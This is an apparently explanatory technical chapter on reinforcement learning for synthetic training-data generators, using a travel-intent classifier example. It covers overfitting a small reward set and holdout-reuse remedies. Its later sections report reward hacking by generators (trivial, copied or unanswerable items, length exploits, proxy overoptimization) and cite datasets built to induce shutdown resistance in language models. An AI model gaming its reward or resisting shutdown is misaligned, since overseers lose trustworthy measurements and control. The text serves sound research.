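These thresholds might not suit short sentences. "I want to book a flight" and "I want to cancel a flight" share five of their seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.71, so the first filter would remove one of them even though they have different labels. Comparing sentences only within the same class would prevent this.

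Deduplication takes much less compute than retraining, but it can't restore kinds of text the generator has stopped producing. If a kind of text has fallen to 1% of the output, 20,000 samples will still contain about 200 examples of it, but if it has fallen to one in a million, they will probably contain none.

### When reinforcement learning preserves or widens variety

Reinforcement learning does not always make the output less diverse. In *Generative Conversational Networks*, Self-BLEU, which is lower for more diverse text, fell slightly at most data sizes. The generators that Thrush and colleagues trained with metagradients switched language without collapsing to a few texts. *OpenSIR* broadened its topics for 200 steps because the reward favoured novelty.

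*PopuLoRA* (2026) got a similar effect by training several models together. When a single model wrote programming problems for itself, its programs became shorter and simpler, and the range of structures stopped growing early. In a population, generators were rewarded for problems that were hard for the students matched with them. Their programs became more complex, and their coverage of 4,096 categories of program structure kept growing through 200 steps. These categories describe only the form of a program, so covering more of them does not necessarily make the problems better training data.

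The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that ordinary fine-tuning shifts probability towards all the new examples and can erase older abilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts outputs the model already produces, so it can leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact. But a generator that can still write about many subjects may answer the cancellation prompt with the same sentence every time.

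### When more diversity lowers accuracy

Variety has a cost when the additional outputs are worse. Gai and colleagues added a general entropy bonus to GRPO on four reasoning tasks and compared the effect with the average number of different correct solutions per problem:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
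| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and can usually do so in several ways. A logic puzzle may have only one solution, so spreading probability more widely mostly produces mistakes. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also found that the direction of KL penalty that kept entropy higher worked less well in mathematics. It suggests that the extra entropy was not useful.

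Training data need more variety than answers to a single problem, but extra variety still lowers the data's value when it comes from useless or wrongly labelled cases. Suppose the two-kinds example has a third kind with no value. An even split among all three maximises entropy across kinds, but the dataset is worth only $1.8/\sqrt3\approx1.04$, little more than the 1.00 it would be worth if the generator produced only kind A.

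*OpenSIR* reports a similar result for difficulty. By default, a problem received a difficulty reward only if at least half of the model's attempts agreed on the answer. When Kwan and colleagues lowered this limit to 10%, the model generated harder problems, but the share of reference answers that matched GPT-5's fell from 71% to 42%. The average mathematics score dropped from 29.57 to 25.97, barely above the untrained model's 25.58. In the travel example, developers should likewise check the labels of unusual sentences before rewarding the generator for writing more of them.

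## Overfitting the examples that set the reward

Even when the generated sentences are varied, readable and correctly labelled, they can raise the score only because they suit the particular requests in the reward set. With only 20 reward sentences, as in the travel example, this is almost unavoidable, so suppose the company has since collected 500 real sentences and uses 200 of them as the reward set.

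### How the reward set reaches the generator

The reward set is never an input to the generator, but every update depends on it. Suppose the company collected many of the reward set's 200 sentences in January, and six of them ask about skis, whereas over a whole year only one request in 200 does. If a batch happens to contain a few sentences about skis, and training on it makes the classifier get all six right instead of wrong, the score rises by 3 points and the update makes such sentences more probable. For real customers, the gain is only half a point. Similarly, if someone labelled a cancellation in the reward set as a refund request, the generator is rewarded for sentences that train the classifier to make the same mistake.

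Accuracy on 200 sentences can take 201 values, so one score carries at most $\log_2 201\approx7.7$ bits of information. With five possible intents, the labels of those sentences contain about 464 bits. Retraining 800 times returns up to 6,100 bits, which is in principle more than enough to convey every label, although retraining noise destroys much of this information. Per-example rewards can carry more. Thrush and colleagues used such rewards to train a generator, and it learned a 32-character identifier it had never seen, which shows that rewards can convey specific content.

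### The best of 100 equal generators

With 200 reward sentences and a true accuracy of 0.80, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}\approx0.028,$$

or 2.8 points. Suppose the developers have 100 versions of the generator, all equally good, and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winner would therefore look about 7 points better than it is, with a score near 87%.

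The real overestimate is smaller because the errors are not independent. All 100 classifiers are tested on the same 200 sentences, and a sentence that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. Much of the error is therefore shared, so it does not affect which version scores highest. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this similarity for 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent.

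If every pair of equally accurate classifiers agrees in this sense on a share $a$ of $n$ sentences, the expected overestimate for the best of 100 is roughly

$$2.5\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{2n}}.$$

If the classifiers are 80% accurate and their errors are independent, their agreement rate is $a=0.68$, and the formula gives the same 7-point overestimate. The overestimate falls to 4.9 points at 85% agreement and to 2.8 points at 95%, which is plausible for classifiers that share their seed data and starting weights. With the original 20 reward sentences, the overestimate at 95% agreement would still be almost 9 points.

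An overestimate harms the classifier only when a lucky version beats a better one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over training settings and found no such harm in about 60% of runs. In the rest, further searching made the result worse, even though those searches did not train a generator on the score.

### When each attempt depends on earlier scores

The 100 versions in this calculation existed before anyone scored them, whereas each version in the training loop depends on the scores of earlier ones. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a holdout set (examples kept out of training for measurement). The error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models chosen in advance, but it can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ when the choices are adaptive.

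Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards that reaches the larger figure. The organisers hold $n$ hidden labels, each 0 or 1. The attacker submits $k$ random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists for each label. Every kept list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance would on average, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. With probability 2/3, the loss of the final list is at most

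$$\frac12-\Omega\!\left(\sqrt{\frac kn}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ stands for at least some constant times the expression in brackets.

With 200 hidden labels, a vote built from 100 random lists scores about 65%, and one built from 400 lists scores about 78%. The best single list would score 59% out of 100 lists and just over 60% out of 400. The true accuracy on new labels is 50% in every case.

REINFORCE is more like this vote than like picking a winner, because its updates add up over all the datasets it scores. Small advantages from luck on the reward set can therefore accumulate in the generator's weights. But the attacker sets every label separately, whereas the generator can change a classifier's answers only through the sentences it writes to train it. A classifier tends to treat similar requests alike, so the generator has far fewer ways to fit 200 individual answers.

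Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem with an ordinary way of building a classifier. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, used the holdout set only to confirm that each correlation had the same direction there, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier can be expected to predict random labels correctly more than half the time.

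### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout set. For each question, such as the accuracy of a classifier, the algorithm computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise and deducts one from a budget $B$. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. To answer $m$ questions to within $\tau$, with a probability of failure of at most $\beta$, the holdout set needs

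$$n=O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\min\!\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

examples. The number of questions appears only in logarithms, so it can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of the questions reveal overfitting.

The constants hidden in the $O$ are very large. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 10 points and a 5% chance of failure, the explicit bound requires about 14 million examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for practical use. Their experiment used weaker settings with 10,000 holdout examples, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting.

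Thresholdout would need to be adjusted for the generator's loop. The classifier trains on the seed data and may score nearly 100% on them, so almost every comparison between seed and holdout accuracy would exceed the threshold and use up the budget. The reward set could instead serve as Thresholdout's training set, with a separate set of real sentences as the holdout set.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own algorithm, gives a weaker guarantee that suffices for a competition. It tracks only the best result so far. If a new submission lowers the loss by more than a step $\eta$, the participant sees its score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again. After $k$ submissions, with a suitable $\eta$, the error in the best score is with high probability at most

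$$O\!\left(\frac{\log^{1/3}(kn)}{n^{1/3}}\right),$$

while no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The proof counts the possible histories. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so a short list of the improvements determines everything the participant has seen.

This guarantee is also too weak for small reward sets. With 100 submissions and 200 examples, the explicit bound permits an error of more than 50 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) says an error of 0.01 requires a million examples, but adds that the Ladder may work better than its proof suggests. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard showed a strong bias, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected for random submissions. A more aggressive attack in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*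 (2016) defeats the Ladder. The attacker notes which changes improve the score, then combines them.

The version that Blum and Hardt tested needs no preset step. It requires an improvement greater than $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two classifiers' losses on each example. If two travel classifiers differ in correctness on 10% of the 200 reward sentences, $s$ is about 0.32 and the required improvement is 2.2 points, so the new classifier must get at least five more sentences right. This threshold is lenient, corresponding roughly to a significance level of 0.15.

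### Little overfitting on benchmarks and in competitions

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years without such safeguards, and large studies found much less damage than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If overfitting had caused the drops, later models should have lost more, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

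*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, where participants see their scores on a public part of the test set and a private part determines the winners. In the competitions judged by accuracy, the two scores usually matched closely, and even for the top submissions any overfitting typically amounted to less than one point. One exception had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 test recordings, but from only seven people. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes both studies as a deep surprise.

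Dataset size explains part of the difference from the travel example. In the four largest accuracy competitions, the public sets ranged from 3,171 to about 530,000 examples. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to measure 257,397 models chosen in advance to within one percentage point, with 95% probability, even without accounting for similarity between the models. By the same kind of calculation, 200 sentences are enough for only about a hundred models, and only to within 10 points.

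The participants trained their models on separate data and used leaderboard scores mostly to decide which model to keep. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder. A policy gradient instead uses every score, including the poor ones, to change the weights. The competition results are therefore more reassuring about choosing between finished generators than about training one on the score.

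Direct evidence from such loops is limited. *Optimsyn* and *INFUSER* both did poorly with 100 reward questions, which could be due to overfitting or to a reward that was too noisy. The language experiments of Thrush and colleagues show that a generator can learn something general from a larger set. They divided 5,150 passages into 2,320 for the reward, 515 for validation and 2,320 for testing. Perplexity fell sharply on held-out passages, and fitting individual reward passages cannot have caused that.

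### Remedies and their costs

Splitting the examples into seed data, a reward set and a test set lets the developers measure the result on test examples that didn't set the reward, though the generator can still overfit the reward set. It also means they can't train the classifier on the reward set or the test set during the loop.

Rotating subsets of the reward set has limited benefit. If each round uses a random 50 of the 200 sentences, the average reward over many rounds equals the score on all 200, so the generator still moves towards the same data, in noisier steps. It is more useful to divide the set into four separate blocks of 50 and use each for a quarter of the updates. The first score on a new block then measures what the generator learned from the earlier ones. But the score on a block of 50 has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the generator can fit 50 sentences faster than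 200.

Reporting only significant improvements, as the Ladder does, would remove most of the reward signal. If 100 equally good generators with independent errors were scored in turn, only about five would set a new record, even with no minimum improvement required, and the other rounds would return the old score. Developers can still use the Ladder to decide which version of the generator to keep, while the policy gradient uses the full scores.

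Early stopping limits how many scores the generator can exploit. The developers check the classifier on a separate validation set every few rounds and stop when that score levels off while the reward keeps rising. This takes more real data, and the developers may miss the turning point if the validation set is small. If two classifiers differ in correctness on 10% of 50 validation sentences, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.5 points. Fixing the number of rounds in advance needs no validation data, but the developers have to guess a good number.

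The final test is reliable only if the developers don't use its result to make further decisions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends setting the test set aside until the analysis is complete. If the developers see a disappointing result, change the KL penalty and test again, they are using the test set as a second reward set.

A classifier may score lower on the test set than on the reward set because of overfitting or because the test sentences are harder. The developers can separate the two explanations by also scoring a classifier trained on the original generator's output. Suppose reinforcement learning raises accuracy from 74% to 83% on the reward set and from 72% to 77% on the test set. The gap grows from 2 points to 6, and the 4 added points may be due to overfitting. But if the reward set has 200 sentences, the test set has 160, and the two classifiers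 disagree on 10% of each, that estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points.

### Dividing 500 real examples

It is easiest to start with the test set, because its size follows from the improvement the developers want to detect. They will compare a classifier trained with generated sentences to one trained without them, on the same test sentences. If the two differ in correctness on 10% of $t$ sentences, the measured gain has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.10/t}$. For a gain of 5 points to equal two standard errors, they need

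$$t=0.10\left(\frac{2}{0.05}\right)^2=160.$$

The other 340 sentences must supply the seed data and the reward set. The table compares several divisions, including one with a much smaller test set. The overestimate is for the best of 100 equally good generators at 95% agreement.

| Seed data | Reward set | Test set | Seed sentences per intent | Overestimate (points) | Standard error of the gain (points) |
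|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 | 160 | 60 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 240 | 100 | 160 | 48 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 140 | 200 | 160 | 28 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 300 | 160 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 250 | 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A split of 140, 200 and 160 is reasonable. Increasing the reward set from 100 to 200 sentences reduces the overestimate by 1.2 points, while going from 200 to 300 reduces it by only another 0.5 and leaves eight seed sentences per intent. The best balance depends on how quickly the classifier improves with more seed data, which the developers can check by training it on samples of different sizes before starting the loop. They should divide the sentences at random within each intent but keep all sentences from one customer in the same part. Otherwise they will repeat the problem of the competition with seven people, where thousands of examples contained much less information than the same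 number of independent examples would.

Once the generator is trained, the reward sentences can be added to the final classifier's training data, because the test set is still untouched. The fair comparison is then with a classifier trained on the same 340 real sentences and no generated ones. That classifier is harder to beat than one trained on the 140 seed sentences alone, and the method may not beat it, since the 200 labelled reward sentences could help more as training examples than as a reward.

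## Samples that raise the score without teaching the task

An untouched test set shows when a generator has overfitted to the reward sentences, but it can miss other exploits. A metric that gives a useless classifier a high score on the reward set will do the same on the test set. Examples that suit one network will raise that network's score on both sets. If the developers reward a surrogate instead of measured improvement, the reward can rise while the test score stays flat or falls.

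### A metric that favours a useless classifier

Suppose the travel company also wants to pick out complaints. Its reward set has 200 messages, of which 180 are ordinary (negative) and 20 are complaints (positive). One classifier always answers "negative". Another finds 12 of the complaints and wrongly flags 15 ordinary messages.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 for ordinary messages | F1 for complaints | Macro-F1 |
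|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds 12 complaints, 15 false alarms | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

A classifier can score well on accuracy without ever finding a complaint, so a generator rewarded for accuracy gains by making the classifier less likely to label messages as complaints. If the generator chooses the labels itself, it can label nearly everything "not a complaint". If the prompts fix the share of each label, it can write only furious complaints, such as "WORST AIRLINE EVER, get me the CEO", from which the classifier learns to treat any calmer message as ordinary. Each of these sentences is readable and correctly labelled, so checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the exploit. It can be detected from the classifier's predictions, because accuracy rises while the share of messages classified as complaints falls towards zero.

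Macro-F1 removes this incentive, but half the score then depends on 20 complaints. For the second classifier in the table, finding one more complaint raises macro-F1 by 1.7 points and avoiding one false alarm raises it by 0.7, while either change raises accuracy by 0.5. The generator can therefore gain more reward by fitting those 20 complaints, and a wrong label among them distorts the score more.

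### Examples that suit one network

The generator can specialise in the architecture, starting weights, optimiser or training length of the classifier used to compute its reward. If the classifier simply counts words, training on "cancel cancel cancel trip" moves its weight for "cancel" three times as far in one step as "cancel my trip" does, which raises the score faster when training is short. A network that takes account of word order may gain little from the repetition. If the classifier always starts from the same random output layer, and that layer happens to favour the refund label, the generator earns reward for sentences that correct a bias other classifiers don't have. Both gains shrink when the developers change the network.

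Ye and colleagues measured how often the effects of training data carry over from one model to another. They used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to search for small datasets that give a language model a chosen behaviour, then trained five other models on each dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five models. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect automated auditors had predicted correctly, but 53% for those whose effect every auditor had missed. So the data that people would find hardest to check by reading was also the data whose effect was most likely to depend on the model. These figures measure whether an effect appeared, not how large it was, so a gain in classifier accuracy could shrink considerably and still count as transferring.

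An obvious remedy is to base the generator's reward on several kinds of task model. *Generative Conversational Networks* proposed this as future work in 2021. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which rewards a tutoring model for what a simulated student learns, still lists it as future work and warns that using a single frozen student risks overfitting to that student's particular failures. Alternating between two architectures need not add retraining runs, but the datasets compared within one step should all be used to train the same architecture, because differences between architectures would otherwise add noise to the comparison.

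### Accurate scorers with exploitable errors

Many surrogate rewards come from a network trained to imitate human judgements. Such a scorer can be highly accurate on ordinary text and still fail as a reward, because training pushes the generator towards text that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, traced this to three causes: wrong labels in the scorer's training data, accidental correlations in that data, and generated text unlike any of it.

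An experiment with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer, demonstrated the effect of wrong labels. The scorer trained on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The half labelled valid included 500 invalid grids that ended in 7, and no other grid in the data ended in 7. The scorer was right on 99.3% of its test data, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was given. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid had produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

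An accidental correlation in human annotations made a translation system worse. Annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, which is reasonable because ellipses are rarely the mistake in a sentence. After training, the generator put ellipses into more than three quarters of its translations, and its BLEU score fell from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another run, it favoured the word "conduct" and wrote that parents "have been able to conduct the campaign day". In a summarization experiment, Pang and colleagues rewarded summaries for being faithful to the source articles. The shortest summary in the scorer's training data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two, presumably because such short summaries contain little that could contradict the article.

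In a loop that measures real improvement, the reward set replaces the human judgements and can have the same defects. If all its refund requests came from one web form and begin with "Ref:", a classifier can score well by detecting the prefix. If the set contains no Spanish messages, the generator isn't penalized for writing data that make the classifier worse at Spanish. A test set collected in the same way would not reveal either problem.

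### Easy, long and unanswerable examples

In *Generative Conversational Networks*, half of the reward depends on the generated example itself, and a generator could earn all of that half by writing "I want a refund" over and over. This exploit would show up as classifier accuracy that approaches 100% on generated sentences but stays flat on the reward set. The paper's published samples include obvious errors, such as "is there one way on i-town on august eighteenth" with the label "city", but there is no evidence that the reward caused them.

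*SPELL* (2025) documents the easy-example exploit in a system where a questioner writes questions about long documents, a responder answers them and a verifier judges the answers. In exploratory runs, the questioner kept writing similar, trivial questions about the same document, which maximised the responder's success rate. The researchers countered this by putting recently solved questions in the prompt and asking for new, harder ones. They also found that a verifier trained on its own majority vote could reinforce its own errors, so they checked its judgements against fixed rules wherever a question allowed it.

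If the reward sums a signal over tokens, the generator can raise it by writing longer answers. When every token contributes 0.02, an answer of 50 tokens earns 1 and one of 500 tokens earns 10, whether or not the longer one teaches more. When this exploit occurs, average length and total reward rise together, but the reward per token does not rise. *Ask to Distill* therefore divides the sum by the square root of the length. Dividing by the full length would overcorrect, since a very short answer with one informative token would then beat a longer one with many.

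Rewards for difficulty favour questions that nobody can answer correctly. They usually depend on the pass rate $s$, the share of a model's attempts that match the reference answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) rewards a question writer when the solver does badly, and relies on a KL penalty to keep it from writing meaningless text. Other systems give no reward if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and $1-s$ otherwise. With eight attempts per question, the average rewards are as follows:

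| Generated question | Chance that one attempt matches the reference answer | Reward $1-s$ | Same, but zero if all or no attempts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clear and moderately hard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unanswerable, solver guesses among five options | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Easy, but with a wrong reference answer | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Excluding questions that no attempt solves removes most of the reward for wrong answers, but an unanswerable question still earns more than a good one. *SPICE* (2025) gives the highest reward at a pass rate of 50%, so a question that the solver answers by guessing among five options would earn less. But a question with two equally plausible answers, such as whether "I can't make my flight" is a cancellation or a change, would still get the full reward. *SPICE* also takes each reference answer from a real document,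 so the generator can't invent one. *D²Evo* (2026) uses the solver's most common answer as the reference, so a consistent mistake is counted as correct. However, it shows the generator real questions of medium difficulty to keep it from drifting towards trivial or unsolvable ones.

A question generator can also meet a difficulty target with correct but useless questions. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of long multiplication. The generator only has to add digits until the solver fails at the desired rate, then add a few more as the solver improves, without covering any other skill.

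### Convoluted theorems and copied ones

Bailey, Wen and colleagues observed something close to this in a long training run (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026). A solver tried to prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each unsolved target, a generator wrote a related, simpler theorem for the solver to practice on. The generator's reward was $1-s$, or zero if the solver never proved the theorem or if it was among the easiest 30%.

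Eventually the generator filled its theorems' conclusions with chains of alternatives, of the form "A or B or C". Such conclusions appeared in over 80% of its theorems, compared with under 10% of the targets, and grew to nearly ten times the usual length. More theorems were suitable for training, but the solver made no faster progress on the targets. Multiplying the reward by a score from a Guide, a frozen language model that rates each theorem for relevance and clarity, kept the generator's theorems about as long and as simple as the targets. According to a fitted curve, the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it.

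That difference is modest given how visible the collapse was, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about gaps below 1.1 points. The theorems written without the Guide still helped, probably because each prompt contained a real target. When the researchers removed both the targets and the Guide, the generated theorems were no better than having none. The researchers had also written the Guide's instructions after noting flaws in theorems generated during a long trial run, so the Guide may miss flaws that did not occur in that run. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same drift towards artificially complex theorems with a diversity measure that the generator should increase.

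Gradient-based rewards can instead favor copies of the reference example. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a generated theorem for the cosine between its training gradient and that of a reference theorem. In its Lean experiments, the generator's prompt contained the reference theorem. An exact copy with the same proof has the same gradient, so its cosine is 1, the maximum. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies of the one in the prompt, and many differed only in variable names. Multiplying the reward by one minus the word overlap with the prompt kept such copies below 0.5% later in training.

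Novelty alone was not a good reward either. The solver proved 13.6 more targets on average with the combined reward than with a difficulty reward, 3.1 more with the cosine alone and 7.9 fewer with novelty alone. These are single runs in which the solver eventually proved about 2,000 targets, so the ranking is uncertain. The paper's programming experiments used no novelty term and did not include the reference problems in the prompts.

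A reward based on the task model's measured improvement is harder to exploit in these ways, since neither a copy nor an unanswerable question should make the model much better. Sundaram and colleagues make this argument for their reward. But the signal can be too coarse to guide the generator. *CompassPlay* rebuilt their method for programming problems and got only two to four different reward values for every 256 generated problems. After 20 steps, average accuracy on programming tests was 42.2%, compared with 46.6% for the untrained model. This was a single run that departed from the original method in several ways, so it is weak evidence of how well the original works.

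*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) is closer to the travel classifier because its task model detects false statements in generated text. The researchers freeze the detector while it supplies the generator's reward, then train it on the generator's output. If the labels are right, each round could correct detector errors that the generator exploited in the previous round. The method still includes separate components to counter reward hacking.

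### How the true score rises and then falls

An exploited reward usually tracks real quality for a while. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when it stops doing so. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of a human judge. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then trained a generator to raise a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score for the output.

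The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The peak therefore comes at $1/e^2$, or about 14%, of the divergence at which the generator is back where it started. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55.

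Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger generator did not widen the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues also used a simple model to show that random error independent of true quality could not explain the fall in gold scores, since it would shrink the gain without reversing it. The proxies must therefore have had errors that the generator could exploit, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

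*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Evidently the generator could exploit other errors once length no longer raised the reward.

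*CompassPlay* reports a similar problem with generated training data. When the reward is a plain dot product, a generator can raise its reward by producing problems that merely have large gradients. In one pair of runs, the dot-product reward gave higher accuracy on mathematics tests for much of training, but that accuracy then peaked and declined, while accuracy with the cosine reward was highest at the last step. A short experiment would therefore have favoured the dot product, at least for mathematics, although the cosine led over the final quarter of training by 2.3 points in programming and 3.0 in mathematics.

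### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

The exploits described so far left traces in the data or in the score. Ye and colleagues show that ordinary-looking data can produce the intended change in a model even when readers of the data would not expect it. They collected 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses, that induce one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and talking as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

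To test whether people could foresee such effects, 25 machine learning researchers read datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each would induce. Excluding four who failed an attention check left 168 predictions. In 63% of trials, the researchers chose a behaviour that the dataset did induce. Guessing would have succeeded in 50%, because many datasets induce several of the behaviours. If the predictions were independent, the standard error at chance would be about 4 points, so the researchers probably did better than guessing, but not by enough to make their predictions reliable. Counting only the behaviour that the search had aimed for, they were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. By the first measure, a frontier language model reached 86% on the same datasets, although much of its advantage came from choosing resistance to shutdown, which two thirds of the datasets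 induced.

These datasets came from deliberate searches, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training of a generator would produce such effects. A classifier with five possible answers can also show fewer of them than a chatbot can. But the travel developers can't rule them out by reading the sentences. They would have to test the trained classifier on kinds of messages that aren't in the reward set.

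The evaluation was itself open to reward hacking, because language models judged whether a behaviour was present, whether a dataset looked natural and whether its effect was surprising. A search that runs long enough against one judge will find data that exploit that judge's errors. Ye and colleagues therefore used a small, inexpensive judge during the search, then rescored the results with stronger models that the search had never used. By these scores, 6,575 of 9,119 candidate datasets (72%) still raised the target behaviour above its normal rate. The rest presumably include both exploits of the first judge and borderline cases that two reliable judges would score differently.

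A held-out judge corrects only the errors it does not share with the first judge. Two language models may both score fluent text too highly, for instance. The new judge also scored the responses that the trained models had already given, so it could not detect an effect due to a lucky training run. Some effects did disappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again, so a careful evaluation needs both a held-out judge and repeated training.

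### Checks on the finished data

Comparing the results with those of a classifier trained on the original generator's output also helps detect these samples, especially if the developers repeat the comparison with an architecture that never supplied a reward. If reinforcement learning adds 5 points on the architecture that supplied the reward and 0.5 on the new one, most of the gain is specific to the first architecture. It is also worth repeating the comparison with a second optimiser and a longer training run, since the gain may be specific to those settings too.

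Each comparison needs several new random seeds. If scores vary between retraining runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Averaging five runs on each side reduces it to 0.6.

The developers should also choose a second metric before training and keep it out of the reward. If accuracy is the reward, macro-F1 and recall for each intent would reveal a classifier that ignores rare requests. If macro-F1 is already the reward, the number of false alarms is more informative.

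In a label audit, a person labels 100 sentences from each generator without knowing which generator wrote them or which intent each was meant to express. If 10 of the 100 intended labels are wrong, the generator's true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. A second sample should come from the sentences with the highest rewards, where exploits are most likely. Data with a high error rate may still be useful. Sundaram and colleagues found that generated mathematics problems helped even when most of their answers were wrong. However, the model trained on those problems learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, whereas a classifier learns to reproduce each wrong label directly.

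The last check is a plot of reward against test score. The developers save the generator at intervals, for example every 20 updates, and after training they train fresh classifiers on data from each saved version. If both scores rise together, the reward still tracks how well the samples teach the task. If the reward keeps rising after the test score has levelled off or fallen, the later updates raised the reward without making the samples better training data. With 160 test sentences, a difference of 2 or 3 points between two versions could be chance, so only a sustained divergence counts as evidence. If the developers use the plot to choose which version to keep, they need a separate set of real sentences for the final measurement.

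## What reinforcement learning adds over sampling and filtering

Even if the trained generator's data pass all these checks, the developers might have got equally good data with less computation. They could have sampled many sentences from the original generator and kept the best, or used the classifier scores to train a filter instead of the generator. Both alternatives leave the generator unchanged, and they differ from the full loop in how many task models the developers have to train.

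### What a filter can replace

Suppose every text $x$ has a fixed reward $R(x)$ between 0 and 1 that takes little compute to obtain. If the developers sample from the reference model $\rho$ and keep each text with probability $e^{(R(x)-1)/\beta}$, the kept texts follow the distribution proportional to $\rho(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$, which is exactly the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. In the earlier example, 1% of the reference model's texts had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the filter keeps about one text in 100, so 200 sentences require some 20,000 candidates, which a small language model can write quickly.

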